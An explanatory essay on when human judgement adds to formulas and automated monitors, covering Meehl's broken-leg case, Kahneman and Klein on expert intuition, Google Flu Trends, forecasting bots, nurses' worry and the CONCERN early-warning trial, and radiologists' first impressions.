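Meehl described one kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that this one makes the trip much less likely.

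People may think they see exceptions to a formula far more often than they occur. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right, and a clinician overrules it in 100 cases. If the clinician chose those cases at random, the formula would have been right in about 80 of them, so overruling it would correct about 20 mistakes and create about 80.

Now suppose the clinician chooses better which cases to overrule, and the formula was wrong in 40 of the 100, twice its usual rate. The clinician's doubts help to predict where the formula fails, but overruling it still creates 60 mistakes and corrects only 40. Overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the chosen cases. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague feeling that this patient is different may not. This clinician would do better to report the doubt, so that someone could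 lower the formula's estimated chance of being right from 80% to 60% and perhaps order another test.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain. Klein had studied fire commanders, who rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work.

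The two agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. It therefore requires an environment regular enough for cues to reliably indicate what will happen, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn them. A share price gives no such signs, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted it.

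Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition meets these conditions. Feedback can also mislead, as in a story they retell about an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease to the people who had seemed likely to get it.

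A complex adaptive system can meet the two conditions in some respects and not in others. On a hospital ward, an infection produces much the same signs from year to year, and a nurse learns within a day or two whether a suspicion was right. The flow of patients through the ward depends on how dozens of people respond to each other and to the latest targets. A manager who closes a unit may wait a year to see the effects and then be unable to separate them from the effects of other changes. Kahneman and Klein point out that nurses, doctors and auditors tend to be expert at some parts of their jobs and not at others.

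People can sometimes develop skill in systems that adapt. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular enough for people to learn, though opponents adapt in both. Skill seems to depend on whether a regularity lasts longer than it takes to learn. A nurse can learn to recognise a clinical sign that stays reliable for ten years, while a pattern in share prices may disappear within a month because people trade on it. Algorithms face the same limit, although a program that collects data from a hundred hospitals at once may learn a pattern before it disappears.

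Feedback on predictions is harder to get when monitoring leads to actions that affect the outcome. The typhoid doctor infected patients by examining them, which made his predictions come true. A nurse's timely warning can look like a false alarm because treatment prevented the harm. A program trained on the hospital's records learns both errors.

### Knowing more than one can tell

In the 1960s the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and it became an argument against automation, on the grounds that nobody can program rules that experts follow but can't state.

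Experts often struggle to describe the signs they rely on. In the early 1990s, researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. When the researchers took them through particular cases, they found a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses from another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training course. So experts can put some of their tacit knowledge into words when they are asked about particular cases.

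Programs that learn from examples weaken the argument further, because nobody has to state the rules. Engineers can train one to recognise faces by giving it many photographs labelled with the right names. Kahneman and Klein insist that even a child who can't say how a dog differs from a cat must be relying on real cues. If the examples contain those cues, a program may be able to find them too.

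Part of Polanyi's argument still applies to the examples a program learns from. A program can't learn from a sign that nobody records, and it needs enough cases with known outcomes, which may not exist for a rare problem. Training a program this way also reproduces a version of the experts' difficulty, because its developers often can't tell which regularities it relies on and may find out only when one of them stops holding.

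### Forecasters and bots in 2026

Predicting world events is a difficult test of judgement. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein cite the study and concluded that such forecasts were impossible. Over a few months, though, some people do much better than others, and the forecasting platform Metaculus has tested whether AI can match these better forecasters.

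Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, programs that typically search the news and use language models to estimate probabilities. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Each team's forecast combines its members' forecasts, and a negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Tournament | Bots' average score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
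|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 94% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. The spring comparison in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

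The bots made no clear progress against the professionals over the first four tournaments, then nearly caught up by the next comparison. The best professionals still have an edge as individuals. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, though by the summer only four did. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the best ten bots, so many mediocre automated monitors may be no substitute for a few good ones.

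ForecastBench, a second benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to prediction-market prices will follow the market even when the market is overreacting to the news. It also cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus, but Metaculus had not yet published its spring results.

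*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic, gives some support to this worry. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough finished market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the market price they received with the question, and none had clearly beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. If bots do well mainly by copying prices, they depend on whoever sets those prices. But the superforecasters' combined forecast didn't clearly beat the price either, so this part of the benchmark can't show that people know more.

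In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

These bots also narrow the broken-leg exception. Meehl's formula had a fixed list of inputs, so it could not use news of a broken leg. A bot that reads the news can use it if someone has written about the injury. A person still has the advantage when they have seen or heard a decisive fact that nobody has recorded. The bots are also given questions that will have clear answers within months, whereas people who monitor a hospital or a market often have to decide what to ask.

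### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and a benefit that justifies its cost. It also needs conditions that are unlikely to change so much that it becomes obsolete. Complex adaptive systems often do not meet this last requirement, because the system may change on its own or people may change their behaviour in response to the measure.

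Google Flu Trends estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness by counting certain Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official figures, but usually about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the terms that matched best.

With so many terms and so few data points, some matched by accident. Flu and high school basketball share a season, so searches about basketball rose and fell with flu. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the result as still "part flu detector, part winter detector". The engineers updated the model after it completely missed a new strain of flu that spread outside the usual season in 2009.

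The new version, by contrast, overshot the official figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season its estimate was more than double the CDC's. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

Lazer and colleagues compared it with a simple model that projected the official figures forward and allowed for the time of year.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
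|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from earlier CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Old reports from doctors were a better guide to current flu than Google's live searches. But adding the searches to the reports cut the error by another quarter, so the searches contained information that the reports lacked, and Google's mistake was to use them alone.

Press coverage of a bad flu season can't explain two years of overestimates, though it may have made healthy people search more. Lazer and colleagues mainly suspect changes to Google's search engine, which would have altered the searches its flu model relied on. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might see a link to flu treatments. In 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Searches about treatments, and about how to tell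 flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so the explanation remains an inference.

Lazer and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tried to fool Flu Trends, and they distinguish its problem from deliberate manipulation, such as political campaigns trying to make a candidate trend on Twitter because journalists are watching. People gain more by manipulating such monitoring when it works better. *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities* (2014), by the same researchers, adds that large datasets don't have to have Flu Trends' problems.

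### What retraining can repair

Much of the error in Flu Trends was easy to correct. Its errors persisted from week to week, so last week's error helped to predict this week's, and the combined model in the table used that pattern. Regular recalibration against the official figures would have corrected the steady overestimate. Both corrections depended on the CDC's continued collection of its own reports, so nobody could have measured or corrected the error if the agency had closed its reporting network to save money once Google's faster estimates appeared.

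Retraining also needs data from after the change, so it can't help in the first weeks of a new kind of epidemic, when a warning would be most useful. Nor can it supply an input that nobody records. If people are gaming a measure, they can adapt to the retrained version too. If staff act on a monitor's alerts and prevent the harm, retraining on the raw outcomes will make the monitor less sensitive to those cases.

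Staff have to notice that a monitor has decayed before they can retrain it. Take the monitor described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which watches 10,000 events of which 10 are real problems. If its specificity slips to 98%, false alarms double from about 100 to 200, and the staff will soon complain. If its sensitivity slips to 70%, it catches about 7 problems instead of 9, but nobody will know about the extra misses unless someone discovers the problems in another way. Even then, the count is weak evidence of decay, because a monitor that still had 90% sensitivity would catch 7 or fewer of the 10 problems about 7% of the time.

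### Experts after a change

Human experts have the same trouble when conditions change. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper with damaged heat shielding. They can't judge from their experience of ordinary fires how long the building will stand. Doctors sometimes meet illnesses they have never seen, and weather forecasters are worse at predicting hail than ordinary rain.

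But experts can sometimes tell that a case is strange. Kahneman and Klein describe doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis. They consider this a mark of real expertise, and they think people are better at spotting oddities in the world than at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. If so, there is more reason to listen to an expert who says a case looks unfamiliar than to one who feels sure of the answer.

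They also want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement and to watch for relevant changes in its environment, though they acknowledge that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. This will be especially hard for supervisors who see only the algorithm's output, because the output can still look normal after the algorithm has become less accurate.

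## What do people close to a system notice that instruments miss?

A nurse at the bedside sees both the patient and the algorithm's output, unlike a supervisor who sees only the output. Hospitals are a good place to find out how much this helps, because nurses and instruments monitor the same patients, and it usually becomes clear within days which patients got worse.

Many hospitals combine measurements of vital signs, such as pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, into an early warning score. Staff give points for abnormal values and add them up. A high total brings a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. The common scores often detect fewer than a quarter of these sudden declines, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*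 points out that even a patient having a heart attack can get a low score, because some serious illnesses barely change the vital signs at first.

Some hospitals therefore let nurses call the team simply because they are worried. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reports that worry prompted nearly a quarter of the calls at one hospital.

### What worries a nurse

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies to find out what nurses had noticed. They collected 170 descriptions, merged those that meant the same thing into 37 signs, and sorted the signs into ten indicators.

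| Indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, unfinished sentences, a growing need for oxygen |
| Circulation | Clammy skin, cold feet, slightly paler than usual |
| Temperature | Fever, shivering |
| Mental state | Drowsy, confused, slower than before |
| Agitation | Restless, pressing the buzzer more often |
| Pain | New or increasing pain |
| Unexpected course | Not recovering as expected, not eating |
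| The patient feels unwell | A feeling of impending doom |
| The nurse's impression | Changed behaviour, a look in the eyes |
| Knowing without a reason | A gut feeling |

The first four overlap with the vital signs, though nurses often reacted to changes too small to add points to a score. Nurses can also know why a reading looks normal. If a nurse keeps turning up a patient's oxygen, the level in the blood may hold steady while the lungs get worse. Bainbridge worried about automatic controllers hiding a slow drift in this way, but a nurse who makes the corrections knows how much the patient has needed.

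Nurses often mentioned gut feelings in interviews, but these did not appear in the studies that analysed actual calls to rapid response teams. Neither did the nurse's general impression or the patient's own sense of being unwell. Nurses may look for a more respectable reason before they call, or the forms may have no space for a hunch. A program trained on those records would not learn about this tacit knowledge.

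In seven of the studies, nurses worried before the vital signs got worse. This is weak evidence, because most of the research looked back at patients who had already deteriorated. Nurses are likely to remember the worries that came true, and such studies can't show how often nurses worried about patients who didn't deteriorate.

### How often the worry is right

To count the false alarms, someone has to record the worry before the outcome is known. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes nurses doing this in four units of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital. They gave each patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated it if they changed their minds. A score of 2 or more meant they thought the patient was getting worse. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

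The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers examined each case without knowing the nurse's score, and a majority confirmed 380 of them (77%). Nurses in their first year were right less often than the others (68% against 79%). The 112 false alarms amount to one in every 278 patient-shifts. On a ward with 28 beds and three shifts a day, that is about one every three days. But the nurses contacted a doctor or other senior clinician 1,314 times in total, and the reviewers never examined many of those calls.

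The reviewers' standard was fairly lenient. They confirmed a case if the patient was clearly getting worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. Transfer to intensive care is a stricter test. A Worry Factor of 4, the nurses' highest level of worry, had a likelihood ratio of 40.4, meaning it multiplied the odds of a transfer in the next 24 hours by about 40. This is a very strong signal, but transfers were so rare that the risk rose only from 0.15% to 5.8%.

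Romero-Brufau and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.92, or 0.96 if all five levels of the scale count separately. This number is the chance that a patient who will soon need intensive care has a higher score than one who won't, with ties counting as half. For common early warning scores, it is between 0.62 and 0.78. These figures come from different patients, and the nurses had seen the vital signs, so the comparison doesn't show that nurses predict better than the scores. Much of their worry may have repeated what the instruments showed. Testing whether nurses notice something the instruments miss would require comparing patients with the same early warning score, which this study did not do.

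The nurses' worry also affected the outcome. When it rose during a shift, they contacted a clinician more than nine times out of ten, and that contact may start the process that ends in a transfer. This makes worry look more accurate than it is. Successful treatment again makes it look less accurate, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

A second nurse scored 611 of the patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was getting worse. But nurses rated about 98% of patients as "not getting worse" at the start of a shift, and two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would agree more than 95% of the time. The result would mean more if the second nurse mostly scored sicker patients.

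### Asking the parents

Parents usually have no medical training, but they know how their child normally behaves. In 2020, Monash Health, a hospital service in Melbourne, decided to ask them. Staff asked the parent or other carer, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs taken after the first assessment.

The study of the answers covered 73,845 emergency visits by children, but staff recorded an answer in only 24,239 of them, about a third. They may have skipped the question when a child looked well, or when a very sick child kept them busy. The results therefore apply to the families whose answers staff recorded, and those families may not be typical.

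Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* that 6.9% of children whose carers were worried went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. Monash University's announcement, *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health*, describes the children of worried parents as around four times more likely to need intensive care. But worried parents tend to have sicker children, and staff can see much of that sickness themselves.

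Adjusting for age, urgency on arrival, abnormal vital signs and several other factors gives a better comparison. This reduced the odds ratio for intensive care from 4.04 to 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11), according to *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an article for children's doctors from Don't Forget the Bubbles. For a child whose risk would otherwise be 1.8%, an odds ratio of 1.72 means a risk of about 3.1%.

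Abnormal vital signs were less strongly linked to intensive care after the same adjustment. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.12 for heart rate to 1.26 for breathing rate, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025).

This is good evidence that parents know something the recorded signs leave out, since the adjustment is roughly equivalent to the test for lost nuance. It is weaker evidence that parents are better monitors than instruments. The analysis classed each vital sign only as normal or abnormal, which discards most of the information in the reading. The signs also overlap with each other and with the urgency rating, so each adds little once the others are included. The analysis also did not adjust for chronic illness, which may make parents worry more and doctors quicker to use intensive care.

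Parents also missed many cases. Judging by the percentages, about half of the children who went to intensive care had carers who never said they were worried. When a child had both a worried carer and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first in only 19% of cases, but in those it came a median of seven hours earlier.

Hospitals may learn of relatives' concerns only if they ask. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* covered 12 patients at two sites who had become seriously ill, and only one patient's notes mentioned a relative's concern. Monash Health staff now monitor carers' concern as a vital sign, according to the organisation's *Trust the parents*.

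### Inferring worry from records

Asking nurses for a worry score adds to their paperwork. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that infers worry from the records nurses already keep. The system is called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses).

CONCERN mostly uses how often and when nurses record observations, and largely ignores the values. Suppose a ward's policy requires vital signs every six hours, but a nurse takes one patient's every two hours, even overnight. Every reading may be normal, but the nurse has evidently seen a reason to keep checking. The system also uses comments typed beside a reading, the content of nursing notes, extra medicines given when needed, and scheduled doses withheld. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*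 (Rossetti, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who withholds metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse, usually around 90, is around 60, a rate that would not normally set off an alarm.

Every hour, the system processes the previous 24 hours of records and puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. Doctors and nurses see the icons when they log in, and can click an icon to see the reasons for it.

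Rossetti and colleagues tested whether the records added anything to the vital signs by putting CONCERN and two common early warning scores into the same statistical model. With the other scores held constant, patients rated red by CONCERN had 6.69 times the risk of a serious event at a given moment as those rated green. High ratings on the two vital-sign scores multiplied this risk by only 1.74 and 1.59. The nurses' behaviour therefore contained information that these scores lacked. Part of CONCERN's advantage may come from its training on the same hospitals' records, whereas the other scores follow fixed rules.

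Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* credits the system with detecting deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. In the 2021 study, an event 48 hours after a red icon was about as likely as an event 6 hours after a high vital-sign score. This 42-hour difference does not mean that staff would learn of a typical patient's deterioration 42 hours sooner.

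*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on 63,285 intensive-care patients from a database of American hospitals. Its models had to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead.

| Information used | Events detected | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 24% | 12% |
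| How often staff recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The combined model did best, although it still missed nearly three-quarters of the events. Some of its lead over the vital-sign score may come from training, because the score was a fixed rule, while Wan and colleagues trained the other two models on data. To measure fairly what the nurses added, the combined model would have to be compared with a trained model that used only vital signs. The patients who did well were also within 36 hours of discharge, when staff would probably check them less often anyway.

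### The CONCERN trial

Good predictions help patients only if somebody acts on them. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested whether the icons changed patient outcomes in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024). They randomly chose 37 of 74 units in four American hospitals to display the icons, while the other 37 continued usual care. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays.

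| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

The death rate was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to the research digest NEJM Journal Watch. The usual-care group had slightly more coexisting illnesses and included 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 in the CONCERN group, but the analysis adjusted for both differences.

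The extra transfers to intensive care may be how CONCERN saved lives, if doctors moved patients while treatment could still help. But some of those patients might have recovered without it. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, admires the trial but asks whether each rescue was needed.

The transfers also complicate the death count. Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first event, so a patient who went to intensive care and later died counts as a transfer. (The four rows of the table and the patients discharged alive add up exactly to the total number of stays, as they would if each stay were counted once.) After adjustment, the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than expected. Most of the extra patients in intensive care probably survived. But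 if some died, the icons reduced deaths by less than the hazard ratio suggests, and a count of all hospital deaths would be needed to measure the difference.

Rossetti and colleagues report that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and their average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both give a reduction of 8.6%, which is still about 15 hours per patient. The version in *Nature Medicine* still pairs 11.2% with a ratio of 0.91, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025).

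Because the comparison was with usual care, the trial can't show that nurses notice more than instruments do. Testing that would require a third group of units, with equally prominent icons based only on vital signs. The trial does support making nurses' concern visible to everyone who treats the patient. Rossetti and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, but the doctors may not.

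At the Mayo Clinic, when a nurse's worry reached the highest level, a clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. Byrne and colleagues describe research in which many nurses did not call the rapid response team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria. An icon alerts the whole team without anyone having to make that call. Gleason notes that it can also reflect other people's worries, for example when a relative rushes out to fetch the nurse, who then checks the patient again.

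### What if nurses watched less?

CONCERN works only as long as nurses keep watching patients and recording what they do. If a hospital cut its nursing staff because it found the icons so reliable, the remaining nurses would have less time for extra checks. The system would tend to treat the missing checks as a lack of concern, so icons could turn green simply because nobody had checked the patients.

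The same thing could happen on a smaller scale without any cuts. A nurse who trusts a green icon may check that patient less often, which helps to keep the icon green. A nurse who wants a doctor to come could record extra readings to turn the icon red. Gleason points out that nurses on a busy shift may also take readings on time but enter them later, so the icons may be slowest to change when the ward is under most pressure.

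Rossetti and colleagues thought nurses might change how they kept records, and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first site, they decided it needed no update. The system also sends an email if the amount of data for any variable differs from past levels. This should catch a sudden drop in recording, though a slow decline may be harder to spot.

### Could better sensors replace them?

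The instruments in these studies were fairly crude. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* notes that ordinary early warning scores rely on measurements taken hours apart. Newer devices can measure vital signs continuously, and a Dutch project described in *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* is developing an AI camera to watch patients after heart surgery. A nurse with several patients cannot watch each of them constantly. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* cites a study of 49 unplanned transfers to intensive care that linked 46% of them to insufficient monitoring by nurses.

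Such devices seem able to detect many of the ten indicators. A camera could plausibly detect pale skin, restlessness or laboured breathing, and software could ask patients whether they feel worse. Knowing what is normal for a particular person is harder. A mother who finds her daughter strangely quiet is comparing her with years of ordinary days, while a camera in an emergency department may have only an hour of video.

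Nurses also learn things by handling patients. Rossetti and colleagues mention a nurse who turns a patient in bed and sees that the blood pressure takes longer to recover than it did before. A sensor can record the slow recovery, but the software would also need the time of the turn, and someone would still have to turn the patient.

More frequent measurement creates more chances for false alarms. A device that checks a patient every minute makes 360 times as many checks as a nurse who comes every six hours. To limit false alarms, its designers would have to make each check far more specific or require several abnormal readings before an alert.

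A hospital could use the test for lost nuance to find out whether a new sensor makes the nurses' worry redundant, as long as the nurses recorded their worry without seeing the sensor's output. It would have to run the test before cutting back the nurses' rounds, because nurses who made fewer rounds would record little worry to test.

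## Does recognising a pattern require conscious attention?

Even if such a test showed that nurses' worry added nothing to a sensor's readings, some people would still want a nurse at the bedside, because they think a machine that isn't conscious must miss something. But "conscious" has at least two meanings, and their argument is hard to assess until we know which one they intend.

### Access and experience

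In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block called consciousness a "mongrel concept" because people use the word for different things. Information is access-conscious if a person can reason with it and use it to guide deliberate action and speech. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to hear a sound or be in pain.

Experience and access usually occur together, but Block describes a case where there may be experience without access. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a deafening drill has been running outside for some time. Block thinks you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Researchers disagree about such cases. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026)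 that some researchers think access is all there is to consciousness.

The usual reasons for keeping people involved in monitoring mostly depend on access:

| Reason for keeping a person | What it requires |
|---|---|
| They can say what they noticed | Access |
| They can connect separate signs, or question the measure | Access |
| They get a gut feeling that something is wrong | Access to the feeling, but not to its causes |
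| They care what happens | Access, and perhaps experience |
| They can answer for the decision | Access, and a position in which others can hold them responsible |

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often say that some images look bad before they have found anything specific. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* with 49 breast imaging specialists, who saw each image for half a second. In most of the experiments, they then clicked on an outline of the breast to mark the most likely location of an abnormality. They also rated how abnormal the image was. Half the original mammograms showed cancerous abnormalities, all of them subtle.

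The radiologists could tell that something was wrong, but not where. When they saw both breasts of the same woman, their $d'$, which measures how well people distinguish signals from non-signals, was 1.14 (guessing would give zero). But only 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormal area, compared with 18% expected from random clicks.

In further experiments, Evans and colleagues looked for the source of this impression:

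| Image shown for half a second | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| One breast, containing the abnormality | 1.16 |
| The same woman's other breast, which looked normal | 0.59 |
| A small patch containing the abnormality | 1.47 |
| A small patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 0.33 |
| A small patch from the other breast | 0.40 |

Something in the tissue evidently differs even far from the visible abnormality. The difference seems to lie in fine texture, because radiologists did almost as well as usual with images containing only fine detail ($d'$ of 0.97) and poorly with images containing only coarse detail (0.26). In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) found a similar signal in earlier mammograms of women who were diagnosed only later.

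The signal is too weak to use alone. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers, told WBUR (2016) that radiologists were right about 75% of the time, and that nobody should ever screen for cancer this way. About 0.3% of screened women have cancer, according to Evans and colleagues. If radiologists correctly classified 75% of women with cancer and 75% of women without it, then among 10,000 women they would flag about 22 of the 30 who have cancer, along with about 2,500 who don't.

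First impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice. Only 13 met the minimum standard for consistency between their own two sets of ratings, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

These experiments show that experts can recognise a pattern without searching for it or being able to point to it, but not that recognition is unconscious. The radiologists were paying attention to the image, and half a second is long enough to look deliberately at about two places. They could also report their impression, although, like the nurses who worried without knowing why, they couldn't say what it was based on.

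A program may be able to find the same pattern. According to *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, measurements of the whole image predict what radiologists will think at first glance. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, 19 radiologists assessed 60 cases both at a glance and in the usual way. The researchers concluded that first impressions add to what people or machines find through detailed inspection. If so, first impressions contain information that today's software misses, but software that measured the right textures might recover it.

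Blindsight is a stronger case of recognition without consciousness. Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter flashes a line there and asks them to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, they often guess correctly. But they discriminate less well than people with normal sight, and they need someone to ask the question. Needing to be asked would be a serious weakness in a monitor, which has to raise the alarm unprompted.

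### The gorilla in the lung scan

Consciously attending to one thing can also make people miss another. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last set, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

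The radiologists who missed the gorilla were busy searching for something else, so this was inattentional blindness rather than a lapse of vigilance. Their training did not cause it, because none of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla either.

Training did seem to make a difference with fingerprints. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They see this as a sign of skill, since experts had learned to filter out things that, like the gorilla, were largely irrelevant to matching the prints.

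The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the problem in radiology, and some of them used unexpected findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. Perhaps radiologists should ignore a gorilla in a lung scan, since it is harmless, but a filter that removes it may also remove important findings. A program that flagged anything unlike a normal lung would probably have caught the gorilla, but it would also have raised many false alarms.

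### What conscious processing might do

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, offers an explanation for the successes and the failures. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the version they helped to develop. The brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly without consciousness. One system might analyse faces while another controls posture. When the brain selects a piece of information for the workspace, all the other systems receive it, and the person can then talk about it, remember it or combine it with something else.

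This sharing helps with new problems because systems that normally work separately can combine their skills. The workspace is also involved in self-monitoring, in which people detect their own errors, judge whether they are likely to reach a goal, and recognise what they don't know. They can then decide to look for something else. However, the workspace holds roughly one thing at a time, so a radiologist searching for nodules may not become aware of an image of a gorilla in the scan.

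Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments that suggest some patterns can be detected only consciously. In one, people hear short sequences of tones such as AAAAB. The brain reacts to the change from A to B even during sleep or coma. But if most sequences end in B, AAAAA becomes the surprising one. Detecting it requires a model of the whole sequence, and only conscious people seem to manage it. Similarly, people can learn to associate two events without awareness if the events overlap, but not if a second or two separates them.

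On this evidence, people can recognise simple or well-practised patterns without much conscious processing, but they need it to notice a break in a longer pattern or to connect events over time, as when a nurse links a patient's confusion this morning to a fall last night.

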